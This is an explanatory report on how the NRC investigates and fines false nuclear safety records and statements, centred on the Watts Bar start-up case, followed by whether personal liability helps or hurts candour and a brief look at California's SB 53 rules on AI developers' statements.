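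Prosecutors charged him under section 1001, the general false-statements law, and section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act, which together carried up to seven years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Indian Point Supervisor Charged In White Plains Federal Court*). In October 2013 he pleaded guilty to the section 223 count alone. The judge sentenced him to 18 months' probation and a $500 fine (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Indian Point Supervisor Sentenced In White Plains Federal Court*). In April 2014 the NRC barred him from licensed work for a year.

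Prosecutors had used section 223 in a similar case two years earlier. Michael McCarrick, a radiation protection technician at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, pleaded guilty to falsifying fit-test records for 32 workers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2011).

The NRC issued Entergy a severity level III notice of violation over Wilson's conduct but did not fine it, because the company's own staff had found the problem and the company had corrected it promptly. The agency's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* records that the false data let Indian Point avoid a required shutdown of both reactors, so the company benefited from the lie, at least for a time.

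### Recent cases

Some false records come from outside the plant. In a case that came to light in 2021, two men created false calibration certificates for acoustic emission equipment, which detects flaws in metal by the sound they give off. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, fifteen of the certificates went to nuclear plant owners 29 times, in test reports that the NRC required. An external audit exposed the false certificates. The NRC's Office of Investigations looked into the case, and a court sentenced both men. The equipment may have worked, but the plants had no valid evidence that it did.

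In its report for fiscal 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission highlights five OI investigations, four of them about suspected false records. OI substantiated three of the four:

- A radiation safety officer deliberately failed to keep complete and accurate information about a spill.
- A senior reactor operator put inaccurate documentation into the system that his plant used to track and fix problems. The case ended in a confirmatory order for the licensee and notices of violation for two former operators.
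- Another radiation safety officer deliberately skipped the yearly coordination with local police, and did not keep the required records of it. NRC inspectors had noticed inconsistencies in the licensee's paperwork.

In the fourth case, OI cleared the trainee reactor operators of deliberate falsification after finding that people widely misunderstood the requirements. At San Onofre, by contrast, OI could show that the fire watch knew what a proper round involved. A false signature looks the same in both cases, so investigators have to find out what the signer thought it meant. The trainees' confusion did not necessarily clear their plant, because a licensee can break the accuracy rule without intent and is responsible for making sure its trainees understand the requirements.

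OI does not count false records as a separate category, so its statistics do not show whether such cases are becoming more common.

### How the false records came to light

| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An insider's report | Three Mile Island | Anything that colleagues do not see or prefer not to report |
| An unannounced spot check | San Onofre | Every shift that nobody visits |
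| Door and badge data | The reviews after the 1992 warning | Whether the person looked at anything once inside, and false data that involve no movement, such as Wilson's |
| The licensee's own review | Indian Point | Forgeries good enough to satisfy the reviewers |
| An NRC inspection | The police-coordination records | False records that agree with one another |
| An outside audit | The calibration certificates | The harm done before the auditors arrive |

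Insiders can reveal things that no database records, such as an instruction to get a good result. But they have to notice the problem, and then someone has to act on what they report. The colleague at San Onofre was suspicious, but a hard hat reassured him. At Waterford, a supervisor received the information and did nothing with it.

Door records are harder to falsify because the person who forges the log does not control them. Once someone checked them at San Onofre, it took only hours to solve the case. The plant had door records for the whole period, so it could have caught the forger in 2001 by comparing them with the logs for a few shifts. Scanners and electronic tour systems make that comparison routine, but even a perfect record of someone's movements would not show whether that person would have noticed smoke.

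A company's own review has a different weakness, since it often has to question the people who made the records. Wilson invented his results only after the review team started asking about them. The team could have reduced this risk by copying the database before asking questions and by getting the repeat results directly from whoever analysed the samples.

These cases can't show which method works best overall, because they include only the falsifications that somebody found. A fire watch who walked through every door without looking at anything would probably not have been caught.

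### Why the licensee is responsible

San Onofre's fire protection programme required a record of the time, date and place of each round. The false sheets therefore put Southern California Edison in violation of the accuracy rule, even though a contractor's employee had signed them and deceived the company too. As in the North Anna case, a company violates the rule even if its managers did not know the information was false.

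The licensee decides how much checking to do, which is a reason to hold it responsible even when a trusted worker sets out to deceive it. Southern California Edison had stopped using the scanner, had no periodic audits of the rounds and left the midnight shift largely unsupervised. The fire watch had no control over those decisions. If she alone were responsible, a company could save money on supervision and blame its contractors for what followed. The NRC also asked the company how it had responded to earlier industry warnings about fire watches who skipped their rounds.

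The NRC did not fine the companies at San Onofre, Waterford, Grand Gulf or Indian Point, even though they were responsible for the false records. It has a reason to be lenient, because companies have less reason to look for false logs if they expect a fine for each one they find. But leniency also weakens their incentive to prevent falsification. The orders did require real work from the companies. San Onofre's order, for example, required periodic sampling of rounds and logs, which could have caught the false entries years sooner.

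## Watts Bar: false accounts of a reactor start-up and how a fine is set

The NRC was less lenient with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned power company, after a mishandled start-up at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in November 2015. Five years later the NRC proposed to fine the TVA $903,471. In 2021 the NRC withdrew about two-thirds of the fine and kept only the part for a shift manager's false statements to investigators.

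### The start-up on 11 November 2015

Water expands as it heats, so operators warming up a reactor have to drain some from its cooling system. They watch the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. At Watts Bar's first reactor, which was restarting after a maintenance outage, the normal drain line was out of service while workers repaired a valve. Water could drain only through a backup line called excess letdown or through the residual heat removal system, which cools a reactor when it is shut down. The start-up procedure required operators to take the heat removal system out of service before they heated the reactor much further, which would leave only excess letdown.

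The night shift had put off the next stage because of the repair. The day shift went ahead, and the reactor passed 200 degrees Fahrenheit at 9:54 a.m. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations* (2020) summarises evidence that nobody on the crew thought this was a good idea. None of them had ever heated up the reactor on excess letdown alone or trained for it, and they did not know how much water the excess letdown line could carry.

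It could not carry enough water, and over the next hour and twenty minutes the level in the pressurizer rose from about 45% to 79%. After failing to stop the rise by other means, the operators reopened two valves to restore the heat removal route and regained control before the level set off an alarm. They skipped the required step of starting the system's pump first, because the pump might have cooled the reactor back below 200 degrees and undone the change of stage. The shift manager later acknowledged that returning to the earlier stage would have had no safety consequences.

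The NRC found that the event caused no actual harm but could have been significant in different circumstances.

### Pressure to keep to the schedule

During an outage, a team in the plant's Outage Control Center (OCC) manages the schedule. The operations director, who was working there that day, told investigators that "the whole OCC team was pushing to move forward". An employee saw him tell the shift manager to take the heat removal system out of service as soon as possible. The shift manager said he wanted to wait for the normal drain line, but gave in when the director challenged him. The director later admitted that he had never seen a heat-up on excess letdown in 15 outages, and that waiting would have taken no more than six hours.

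According to the covering letter to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020), numerous operators described a wider pattern in which senior managers would delay a step only if the control room showed that it was unsafe or against procedure. The plant's written procedure instead told operators to stop when unsure.

Two days before the event, another manager had a line in the start-up procedure changed from "raise" the water temperature to "initiate" heating. The change let operators continue before the water reached 135 degrees. He had it processed as a minor edit, reviewed and approved it himself, and later admitted that its purpose was to stay on schedule.

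### What the log and later accounts left out

On the afternoon of the event, the shift manager emailed colleagues to warn them never to let anyone talk them into doing the same. He joked that he had narrowly avoided a trip to Atlanta, where the NRC has its regional office. But the control-room log contained no record of the rising water or the crew's response. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, neither the agency nor TVA could reconstruct the event from the log.

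The NRC heard about the event in late November. On 11 December its senior resident inspector at the plant asked why the crew had opened and closed the two valves. A TVA operator looked into it and sent the operations superintendent the correct explanation the next day. On 14 December the superintendent and the site's licensing manager gave the inspector a written answer saying that one reason was to allow the valve repair. That repair had begun hours before the crew reopened the valves. The same evening the superintendent emailed the plant's senior operators an account that did mention the rising water.

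The Office of Investigations (OI) interviewed the shift manager on 18 December. He said that nobody had raised concerns, that he had believed excess letdown would work, and that nobody outside the control room had influenced his decision. In an email after the interview, he wrote that senior managers had made the decision and that he had not told the NRC so. He later told other interviewers that he had had no idea whether excess letdown would work. OI therefore had a written contradiction from the shift manager himself, whereas at Vogtle it had to infer what managers knew from slides and ambiguous recordings.

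In January 2016 a TVA team drafted an internal review that held both the control room and the outage centre responsible. The team's leader sent the draft to the site vice-president and the plant manager and asked whether it was "roughly right". After the three discussed it by telephone, the final version blamed the control-room crew and faulted the outage centre only for not recognising or challenging the crew's poor decision. But according to the evidence OI gathered, the outage centre had pressed for that decision. TVA repeated the revised account on a slide it showed to NRC managers in February.

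### How the operators' concerns reached the NRC

On 4 January 2016 a hotline run by TVA's inspector general, the company's internal watchdog, received a complaint about a hostile atmosphere in the operations department (TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017)). Eight days later TVA's employee concerns programme received another complaint. The inspector general's staff investigated and briefed TVA's senior managers, but thought the managers tried to minimise the problem. On 24 February the staff took their findings to the NRC, which handled them as an allegation.

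The next day TVA's managers decided to set up a special review team. Its leader planned to convince the NRC that no action beyond the normal was needed. In its draft of 11 March, the team wrote that Watts Bar employees were not afraid to raise safety concerns. The employee concerns programme had hired outside consultants, and a senior executive at the site wrote that the programme's report and the team leader's conclusions were "miles apart".

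On 13 March TVA's chief nuclear officer telephoned the NRC's most senior staff official. Reading from notes the team leader had prepared, he said that two independent internal reviews were complete and agreed with the NRC. But TVA was still working on both reports. The NRC later alleged that the reviews were not independent of each other, and that TVA revised the special team's report after the call to bring it closer to the NRC's views.

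The NRC was not persuaded, and on 23 March it issued a "chilling effect letter", a public warning that workers at a plant may be too afraid of retaliation to report safety problems. In a press release the next day, the NRC (2016) said people outside the control room may also have unduly influenced licensed operators. It gave TVA 30 days to submit a plan.

The NRC's resident inspector had asked the right question in December and received a misleading answer. The inspector general could investigate without relying on the plant managers' account. The shift manager knew he could take concerns to the NRC himself but did not do so. He suggested in his December email that he feared retaliation, though he spoke openly to TVA's own reviewers a few weeks later.

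### From twelve allegations to five violations

OI opened a formal investigation in August 2016 and finished it in May 2019. In March 2020 the NRC sent TVA a list of 12 apparent violations, 11 of which involved possible deliberate misconduct. Six concerned incomplete or inaccurate information, including the written answer to the inspector, the edited review, the February slide and the March telephone calls.

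TVA disputed the allegations at a three-day video conference that July. The notice the NRC issued in November contained only five violations, and only one was under the accuracy rule, for false statements the shift manager made in his interview. The NRC did not cite the other accounts under that rule, although its covering letter criticised senior managers for a lack of candour. According to the NRC, the shift manager had been reluctant to go ahead until his superiors pressed him.

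The NRC also issued notices of violation to two managers and a plant operator, according to its press release (NRC 2020). It did not announce a ban on any of them.

### How the NRC sets a fine

The NRC calculates fines under its Enforcement Policy, which it most recently revised on 27 February 2026. The NRC listed the changes in the Federal Register:

- a separate section on lost or missing radioactive sources
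- a new section on sites that store spent fuel
- new guidance on some actions against individuals
- revised examples of violations at each severity level
- the removal of the written descriptions attached to the colour grades for inspection findings
- the end of a temporary policy on reporting certain errors in radiation treatment

None of these changes the steps for calculating a fine, so the Watts Bar calculation is still a good guide to the method.

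To set a fine, the NRC first determines the violation's severity level. Under the August 2025 version of its policy, it considers whether the violation caused harm, could have caused harm, interfered with the agency's oversight, or was willful (NRC, 2025). Level I violations have serious actual or possible consequences, level II violations have significant ones, and level III violations have moderate ones. Level IV violations are less serious but still more than minor.

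Willfulness can raise a violation's severity level. The NRC considers the person's rank, training and experience, whether they acted deliberately or with careless disregard, how serious the underlying violation was, and what anyone gained. A willful violation is typically a candidate for level III or above, even if the same act would have been level IV as an honest mistake.

The severity level and the type of licensee determine the base amount of a fine. The NRC gives most weight to the gravity of the violation and less to ability to pay. Reactor operators face higher amounts than hospitals or small radiography firms because an accident at a reactor could do far more damage. In 2020 the base amount for a reactor was $240,000 at level II and $150,000 at level III. The NRC does not want a fine to put a licensee out of business or make its work less safe, and it issues an order when it wants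 to stop the work.

The company can then earn credit for finding the violation itself and for correcting it. With both credits it normally pays nothing, with one it pays the base amount, and with neither it pays double. If a level III violation was not willful and the plant has had no other escalated action in the past two years, the NRC considers only the correction, and the company pays nothing if it gets that credit. This gives a company a financial reason to look for its own violations and fix them, provided it expects the NRC to find the ones it misses.

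Finally, the NRC can raise or lower the result. It multiplied Thermal Science's base fine by ten. At Watts Bar it initially found that a supervisor had willfully left the log incomplete, which would normally have raised that violation to level II. It kept the violation at level III because the supervisor was unavailable and TVA could not assess what he had done.

### The arithmetic for one false interview

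The NRC calculated the fine for the shift manager's statements as follows:

1. It set the severity at level II, because the statements were willful and came from a licensed senior operator during an active inspection.
2. The base amount for a reactor at level II was $240,000.
3. TVA got no credit for finding the violation, because the NRC had found it.
4. TVA got no credit for correcting it. The company had dealt with many of the causes of the event, but had not shown that it was taking broad action against willful violations.
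5. Without either credit, the fine doubled to $480,000.
6. The legal maximum for a violation lasting one day was then $303,471, so the NRC reduced the fine to that figure.

The cap cut the fine by $176,529, or more than a third. It also means that a company that earns no credit faces the same maximum fine at level I as at level II, as Gifford (2021) pointed out in *revised TVA letter with CP discussion*, an email about another TVA case. A worse lie would not have increased TVA's fine unless the NRC had counted more violations or more days.

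The NRC treated the interview as a single-day violation, although the false account remained uncorrected for longer. In the North Anna case, Lester Kornblith had argued that a sufficiently serious false statement should count as a continuing violation. If the NRC had taken that approach and counted 14 days, the maximum fine for this interview would have been about $4.2 million.

### How $600,000 of the fine disappeared

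In its December 2020 reply, TVA denied that operators had broken the rule about stopping when unsure. It had argued earlier that this part of the procedure was aspirational and not enforceable. TVA accepted that three other violations had occurred but denied that they were willful. It did not contest the charge over the interview or the fine for it.

In its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021), the NRC maintained that all five violations had happened but agreed with TVA about willfulness.

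| Violation | November 2020 | July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead with the heat-up despite uncertainty | Level III, no fine | Unchanged |
| Reopening the heat removal route without starting the pump | Willful; $300,000 together with the log violation | Not willful, very low safety significance, no fine |
| Leaving the event out of the log | Level III; fined together with the pump violation | Level III, not willful, no fine |
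| False statements to investigators | Level II, willful, $303,471 | Unchanged |
| Changing the start-up procedure as a minor edit | Level III, willful, $300,000 | Not willful, very low safety significance, no fine |
| Total | $903,471 | $303,471 |

In April 2016 the NRC recorded the pump violation as a "non-cited violation", a minor form of finding that carries no fine. The agency reopened it in 2020 because of OI's report, then returned it to the same category in 2021.

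The facts of the start-up had not changed between the two notices, but $600,000 in fines depended on the NRC's judgement of what people had been thinking. Intent can therefore greatly affect the size of a fine. After the revision, TVA faced a fine only for what an employee later told investigators, and not for heating up the reactor against its operators' advice, for changing the procedure or for the incomplete log.

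The NRC gave TVA 30 days to pay, more than five and a half years after the start-up.

### Mediation as an alternative to a fine

With the 2020 notice, the NRC offered TVA mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach a settlement but cannot impose one. TVA disputed the charges in writing instead.

It had already settled a related matter this way. After a mediation session in June 2017 about the work atmosphere at Watts Bar, the NRC issued a confirmatory order in which TVA agreed to extensive corrective actions (Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*). An order lets the NRC require years of specific work, such as training and outside reviews, whereas a fine only requires the company to pay. In return for settling, a company may avoid a citation, a fine or both, as Southern California Edison did over its fire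 watches. The disadvantage is that the public record may then contain no formal finding that the company broke a rule.

### Fines across the industry

The Watts Bar fine was large by recent standards. The NRC took 71 escalated actions against companies and individuals in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis's summary of the agency's enforcement report. Of these, 46 involved users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals and industrial firms, and 23 involved operating reactors.

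| Escalated enforcement in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| All actions | 71 |
| Notices of violation without a fine | 56 |
| Actions with a proposed fine | 12 |
| Fines that involved willfulness | 2 |
| Fines proposed against reactor licensees | 0 |
| Total of proposed fines | $203,400 |

The 12 proposed fines averaged about $17,000. Together they came to less than TVA's fine for one interview, and less than the $372,240 daily maximum for a single violation, which the NRC did not adjust for inflation in 2026. The yearly total averaged more from 2021 to 2025, at $311,400, mainly because of fines against reactors in 2021.

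The NRC considers the high share of notices without fines a good sign because it suggests that most licensees find and correct their own violations. This is reasonable, since the policy rewards them for doing so. But the figures would look the same if the NRC had become less willing to allege willfulness or less able to detect violations, so the totals alone do not show that companies are complying more.

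### Whether such sums deter a large utility

A rough calculation suggests that the final fine was small, only slightly more than the value of the few hours that TVA's managers were trying to save. Watts Bar's first reactor can generate about 1,100 megawatts, so at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, six hours of its output is worth about $264,000. A manager who thought there was an even chance of getting caught would value the fine at about $152,000, less than the cost of the delay. Even this comparison overstates how much the fine would deter a manager from starting the heat-up early, because the NRC did not impose it for the heat-up.

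The fine would also be paid by TVA, not by the person who lied, so it could influence a shift manager only if TVA changed how it trained, supervised or disciplined its staff. TVA has no private shareholders to put pressure on its managers, and most of its money comes from electricity customers. Unlike the Justice Department's penalty at Davis-Besse, the NRC's method for setting fines has no step that removes the profit from a violation, although the agency can consider economic advantage when it assesses willfulness.

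Other consequences probably matter more to a utility than the fine. After the 2016 letter, the NRC kept inspecting the work environment at Watts Bar, and in December 2019 it was still reporting on TVA's progress. Executives had to answer investigators, attend conferences and carry out the 2017 order, and the company hired outside lawyers to contest the notice. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, which would cost its owner far more than any likely fine. A public notice of violation can damage an individual's career, and a ban or prosecution can end it.

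It is hard to tell how well any of this worked. Lochbaum (2017), in *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, cited a report from TVA's inspector general as evidence that the plant still lacked a proper safety culture nearly 13 months after the NRC's letter. The NRC also proposed to fine TVA for repeatedly giving it incomplete and inaccurate information about Watts Bar's outside power supply between 2010 and 2015. The agency's inspection report on the matter dates from 2019, so TVA's managers had not yet faced that penalty when they described the start-up, and the case does not show that fines had failed to deter the company.

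The NRC also tried stronger measures over retaliation at TVA. In August 2020 it announced a $606,942 fine because two former employees had suffered reprisals after raising concerns about a chilled work environment (NRC 2020). It barred a senior executive, Joseph Shea, for five years, but he successfully challenged the ban. The agency withdrew the fine as well in November 2021 (NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021)).

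## Whether personal liability makes people more or less candid

The NRC fined TVA, not the shift manager, for the false statements he made about Watts Bar. The deliberate misconduct rule also lets the agency act against individuals, and the NRC has argued since 1990 that this deters people from lying. Critics worry that it frightens honest people as well. Both may be right, since the same threat can deter some people from lying and others from admitting mistakes.

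### How liability could push in either direction

A ban can end the career of an employee who lied, while a fine on his company barely affects him. In its 1990 proposal for the rule, which Evans (2002) attached to her email, the Commission predicted that orders against individuals would be "an effective deterrent to wrongdoers".

Liability may also help a subordinate refuse an order to mislead. The Commission's examples of people it might act against included an employee who falsifies required records and a company officer who directs employees to give the NRC false information. If a manager tells an engineer to leave a failed test out of a letter, the engineer can answer that both of them could be barred from working anywhere in the industry, which is easier to say to a boss than "you are asking me to lie". The rule can also protect people who speak up, since another of the Commission's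 examples was a supervisor who fires someone for raising safety concerns.

The opposing argument is that personal liability can make people less candid. Someone who discovers her own honest mistake may not report it, because she would have to trust other people to believe that it was a mistake. Managers may also stop answering inspectors' questions on the spot and send everything through lawyers, who have good reason to keep answers short.

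Some checking is useful, because a considered answer is more likely to be right than a quick one. But checking can also remove inconvenient facts. At Watts Bar, internal reviewers held the outage managers responsible for the start-up in their draft, but no longer did so after senior managers discussed it.

A made-up example shows how the two effects interact. A technician finds that she entered a wrong figure in a required log last week. If she reports it, her employer's reprimand will cost her the equivalent of two weeks' pay. If she hides it, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, and she would then face the reprimand plus a penalty equivalent to 30 weeks' pay for knowingly leaving a false record.

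| What the rules punish | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Only knowing falsehood | 2 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Knowing falsehood, plus a five-week penalty for carelessness | 7 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Only knowing falsehood, but she sees a 20% risk that the NRC will wrongly call her error deliberate | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

In the first row, a purely selfish technician would report the error. A penalty for carelessness would lead her to hide it, because she would be penalized for reporting it but would probably not be caught hiding it. With these numbers, distrust would have the same effect if she thought she had more than a 4% chance of being misjudged.

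The chance of detection matters even more. If it rose from 10% to 50%, hiding the error would cost her at least 16 weeks' pay in every row, so reporting would always be the better choice. Real people also care about their colleagues and their self-respect, but the example suggests a regulator that wants candour should consider detection and trust as well as the size of the penalty.

### What commenters feared in 1990

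Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, was among the companies that objected to the proposal. It wrote in a letter of 15 June 1990 that the proposal would significantly increase individuals' exposure to personal liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later recalled that one group of commenters thought punishing careless disregard would discourage people from taking nuclear jobs.

That fear is about recruitment rather than candour, and people who stay in the industry might be as frank as before. But people who expect punishment for things they did not intend have a reason both to avoid the work and to hide their errors.

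Besides promising not to punish honest mistakes, the Commission had offered two safeguards in the proposal. The NRC would not act against an individual if management failures had caused the improper conduct, and the staff would have to consult the Commission before fining an unlicensed individual or issuing an order against one.

Besides giving the commenters assurances, the NRC made a concession by leaving careless disregard out of the final rule. It therefore gave up a direct sanction against unlicensed employees who are reckless with safety information.

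Under the narrower rule, employers could still discipline employees for carelessness. They may even have more reason to do so, because an employee's careless disregard can make the company's own violation more serious. An engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake may worry more about his supervisor than about the NRC.

In its analysis, the Commission argued that penalties and bad publicity encourage compliance, but it did not test this claim about deterrence. It compared the proposed rule only with doing nothing, and it estimated the number of enforcement cases but not the effect on how much people would report.

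### An earlier dispute about honesty and inspections

The NRC had heard a similar objection two years earlier. In March 1988 it proposed a rule forbidding nuclear plants from announcing an inspector's arrival. At several plants, workers had heard that an inspector was there and had time to change their behaviour. The final rule, which Evans also attached to her email, records that the agency received 32 letters. Most commenters thought the rule was unnecessary, too broad and too vague. They also argued that it would show distrust of licensees, make staff less willing to help inspectors, and promote lying, since an employee might have to deny having seen an inspector.

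The NRC replied that the rule covered broadcasting an inspector's presence, not honestly answering a colleague's question. It expected to reserve enforcement for significant, intentional violations. Three years later, it responded similarly to the fears about personal liability, by limiting punishment to people who acted deliberately.

The NRC's main evidence for the 1988 rule was a recent case in which it had cited more than 30 managers and staff at one plant for inattention to duty, chiefly sleeping on watch. It argued that the inattention would have gone unnoticed if the plant had announced the inspector. The agency admitted that it could not measure the rule's benefits without data from before and after. Still, the case shows an advantage of observation over any threat of liability, because an inspector who finds an operator asleep does not need anyone to confess.

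### Which individuals the NRC punishes

Under its August 2025 Enforcement Policy, the NRC normally acts against unlicensed individuals only for deliberate misconduct, with exceptions such as for people who break the rules on protecting security information. It typically requires the violation to have had actual or potential safety or security significance. It also typically takes no action against an employee whose actions resulted from poor training or inadequate procedures.

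Several other practices soften the process. The NRC normally holds conferences about an individual in private, although most conferences with companies are open to the public. It does not normally fine individuals. When a high-ranking person commits a significant violation, the NRC usually starts from a five-year ban, which it may shorten or, in significant cases, make permanent.

These protections have gaps that a nervous employee might notice. The policy is not a regulation, and the Commission can depart from it. Admitting a deliberate violation may reduce the penalty but does not guarantee immunity. The NRC may also give a plant damaging information about someone's trustworthiness before the agency reaches a final decision. The plant must then decide for itself whether to let the person keep working unescorted. It may reasonably allow this, but the person could also lose access over an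 accusation that the NRC later drops.

Licensed reactor operators have less protection. The NRC can act against them for violations that were not even willful, though it rarely does.

Directors and responsible officers of contractors can also face personal fines for staying silent, if they deliberately fail to notify the NRC of a serious safety defect as the regulations require. This avoids part of the problem with punishing false statements, because they can't protect themselves by saying nothing. It could still discourage them from looking for defects, since they can't deliberately fail to report a defect they don't know about.

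### Leniency for oral statements

Fear of liability probably does the most harm in conversation, where people have no time to check what they say. The NRC acknowledges that oral information may be less reliable than a written submission because the speaker has had no chance to reflect or have management review it. But its staff still need to rely on what company officials tell them about significant matters.

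When it decides whether to act on an oral statement, the agency may consider:

- how much the speaker should have known, given their position, training and experience
- whether they had time to check beforehand
- any intent or negligence
- how formal the conversation was
- whether it was reasonable for the NRC to rely on the statement
- how important the information was
- how reasonable the explanation for the error is

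The NRC normally takes no action over an unsworn oral error unless the speaker showed at least careless disregard. The main exception is significant information from a company official. An official might telephone to ask permission to keep a plant running briefly despite breaking a requirement. The NRC has to decide quickly, so a wrong answer can do immediate damage.

The agency may also act on an innocent oral error if it gave the company a record of the conversation and the company did not correct it. Suppose an engineer says in a meeting that a pump passed six tests when it passed five, and the NRC sends the company a summary containing the wrong number. The NRC will probably take no action if the company corrects the number promptly, but it may issue a citation if the company never reads the summary and the error stands. The engineer can therefore speak fairly freely, provided that someone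 at the company checks the summary.

### Leniency for corrected statements

The NRC also gives companies a reason to correct written errors. It generally does not cite a company that promptly corrects an error before the agency has relied on the information or questioned it. Once the agency has done either, it normally takes some action even if the company corrects the error. It also considers how easy the error was to detect and who found it.

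This timing rewards companies that check their own work. But once an inspector has asked a question, the company has lost its best chance of avoiding a citation and has less to gain from a full admission. The policy partly offsets this by penalising delay. The NRC may treat an innocent error more severely if the company later discovers it but does not correct it, or had clear opportunities to notice it. If the company recognises that the uncorrected information is significant, the NRC may issue a separate citation for failing to provide it. In serious cases, the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence.

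David Geisen's decision to put off correcting his slide at Davis-Besse shows why timing matters. If he had called the NRC on the afternoon of the meeting, the slide might have counted as a mistake that the company caught quickly. Every day he waited made it harder to believe that the company wanted the NRC to know about the error.

The NRC has a separate provision for statements that were accurate at first but became wrong because of new information or better technology. The agency normally does not cite a company that corrects such a statement when the new information becomes available. Without this provision, engineers might avoid repeating an old analysis with a better method, in case the new result contradicted what the company had told the agency.

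All these provisions concern what the company submits and corrects. A technician who reports an error to her supervisor cannot control whether the company passes the correction on or how it treats her afterwards.

### Fear of the employer

Employees may fear their managers more than the NRC. In a policy statement on workers' freedom to raise concerns, NRC (1996) noted that the nuclear industry raises and resolves hundreds of concerns every day, but the Commission occasionally hears of retaliation. It warned that workers may keep quiet if they merely perceive that a colleague suffered for raising a concern. The NRC applied this idea at Watts Bar in its "chilling effect letter".

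The statement is about retaliation, but its point about perception probably also applies to penalties from the regulator. Few employees read the Federal Register. They are more likely to hear that Andrew Siemaszko complained of retaliation at Davis-Besse and that prosecutors then used what he told the investigator against him.

A manager's threat may persuade an employee to sign a misleading letter, but the NRC's deliberate misconduct rule gives him a reason to refuse. The rule does not generally require him to volunteer what he knows, however, so he can also comply by staying out of the matter. Personal liability is therefore better at stopping false statements than at encouraging people to come forward.

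The NRC deals with retaliation mainly through the employer. A company that has punished someone for raising concerns normally gets credit for corrective action only if it compensates that person for the harm and improves conditions for speaking up across the workplace.

### Where aviation, banking and company law draw the line

US aviation has a reporting scheme that treats errors differently from deliberate violations. Pilots, mechanics and others can report an incident to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate acts, crimes or accidents.

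The NRC's leniency for corrected statements has a similar aim, but a company must send its correction to the agency that could punish it. A pilot reports to NASA, which has no power over his licence, so he has less need to trust the FAA's judgement of his motives.

British banking regulators can go further than the NRC and hold senior managers liable for poor oversight as well as dishonesty. Under the Senior Managers Regime, introduced for banks in 2016, they can penalise senior managers if the bank breaks a rule in an area they were responsible for and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives managers a strong reason to ask their staff difficult questions, but also a reason to build up a file that shows how careful they were.

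The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to certify its financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the Act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if he acts willfully. The officers must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls over what it discloses. This requirement addresses a weakness of the oath at Davis-Besse, where the person who swore to a letter relied on what colleagues knew, though an officer can still sign without asking enough questions.

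| Scheme | What exposes a person to a penalty | Treatment of an honest error |
|---|---|---|
| NRC deliberate misconduct rule | Knowing violation or falsehood | Outside the rule |
| FAA waiver | Deliberate violation, or an inadvertent one that does not qualify | No fine or suspension if reported in time |
| Senior Managers Regime | Failure to take reasonable steps | Depends on whether the manager acted reasonably |
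| Sarbanes-Oxley criminal penalty | Knowingly certifying a deficient report | Outside the penalty |

The wording of a scheme does not show how people respond to it. If voluntary reports increase after a rule change, people may have become more candid, or more may have gone wrong. Surveys of the people regulated show their opinions of a scheme, but respondents have an interest in lighter rules and may not admit to hiding things. Comparing what people reported with an independent record, such as the door data that exposed the false fire-watch logs at San Onofre, would be more convincing.

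### Error, recklessness and knowing falsehood in the nuclear record

In 1987 the Commission said that some people had withheld information because they feared the label "material false statement." This links companies' liability for honest errors to less reporting, but it was only the Commission's impression, and it concerned an insulting label as much as a penalty.

Personal liability for recklessness is largely untested in the nuclear industry. The final rule left it out, so nobody could observe whether it made unlicensed employees report less. The commenters' fears were plausible, but they were predictions from people and companies the rule would have applied to.

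The NRC's rule against knowing falsehood has not stopped everyone from lying. The shift manager at Watts Bar, for example, lied after the NRC adopted it. Such cases are little evidence of how many people the rule does stop, because a lie that nobody tells leaves no record. They also don't show that the rule has made honest employees quieter, but unreported errors are just as hard to count.

The NRC can act against reactor operators for unintended violations, but not against the unlicensed technicians who work in the same plants. Comparing the two groups could test whether liability for error discourages reporting. If it does, operators should be slower than technicians to report their own mistakes, after allowing for differences in training, supervision and type of work. Any difference would be harder to detect because the NRC is reluctant to punish operators for such violations.

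## Laws against false statements by AI developers in California, New York and the European Union

Laws for AI developers in California, New York and Illinois exempt a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The European Union can fine companies for wrong or incomplete answers to regulators, but its provisions on false information do not cover what companies tell the public.

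### California: SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

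A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control.

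California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

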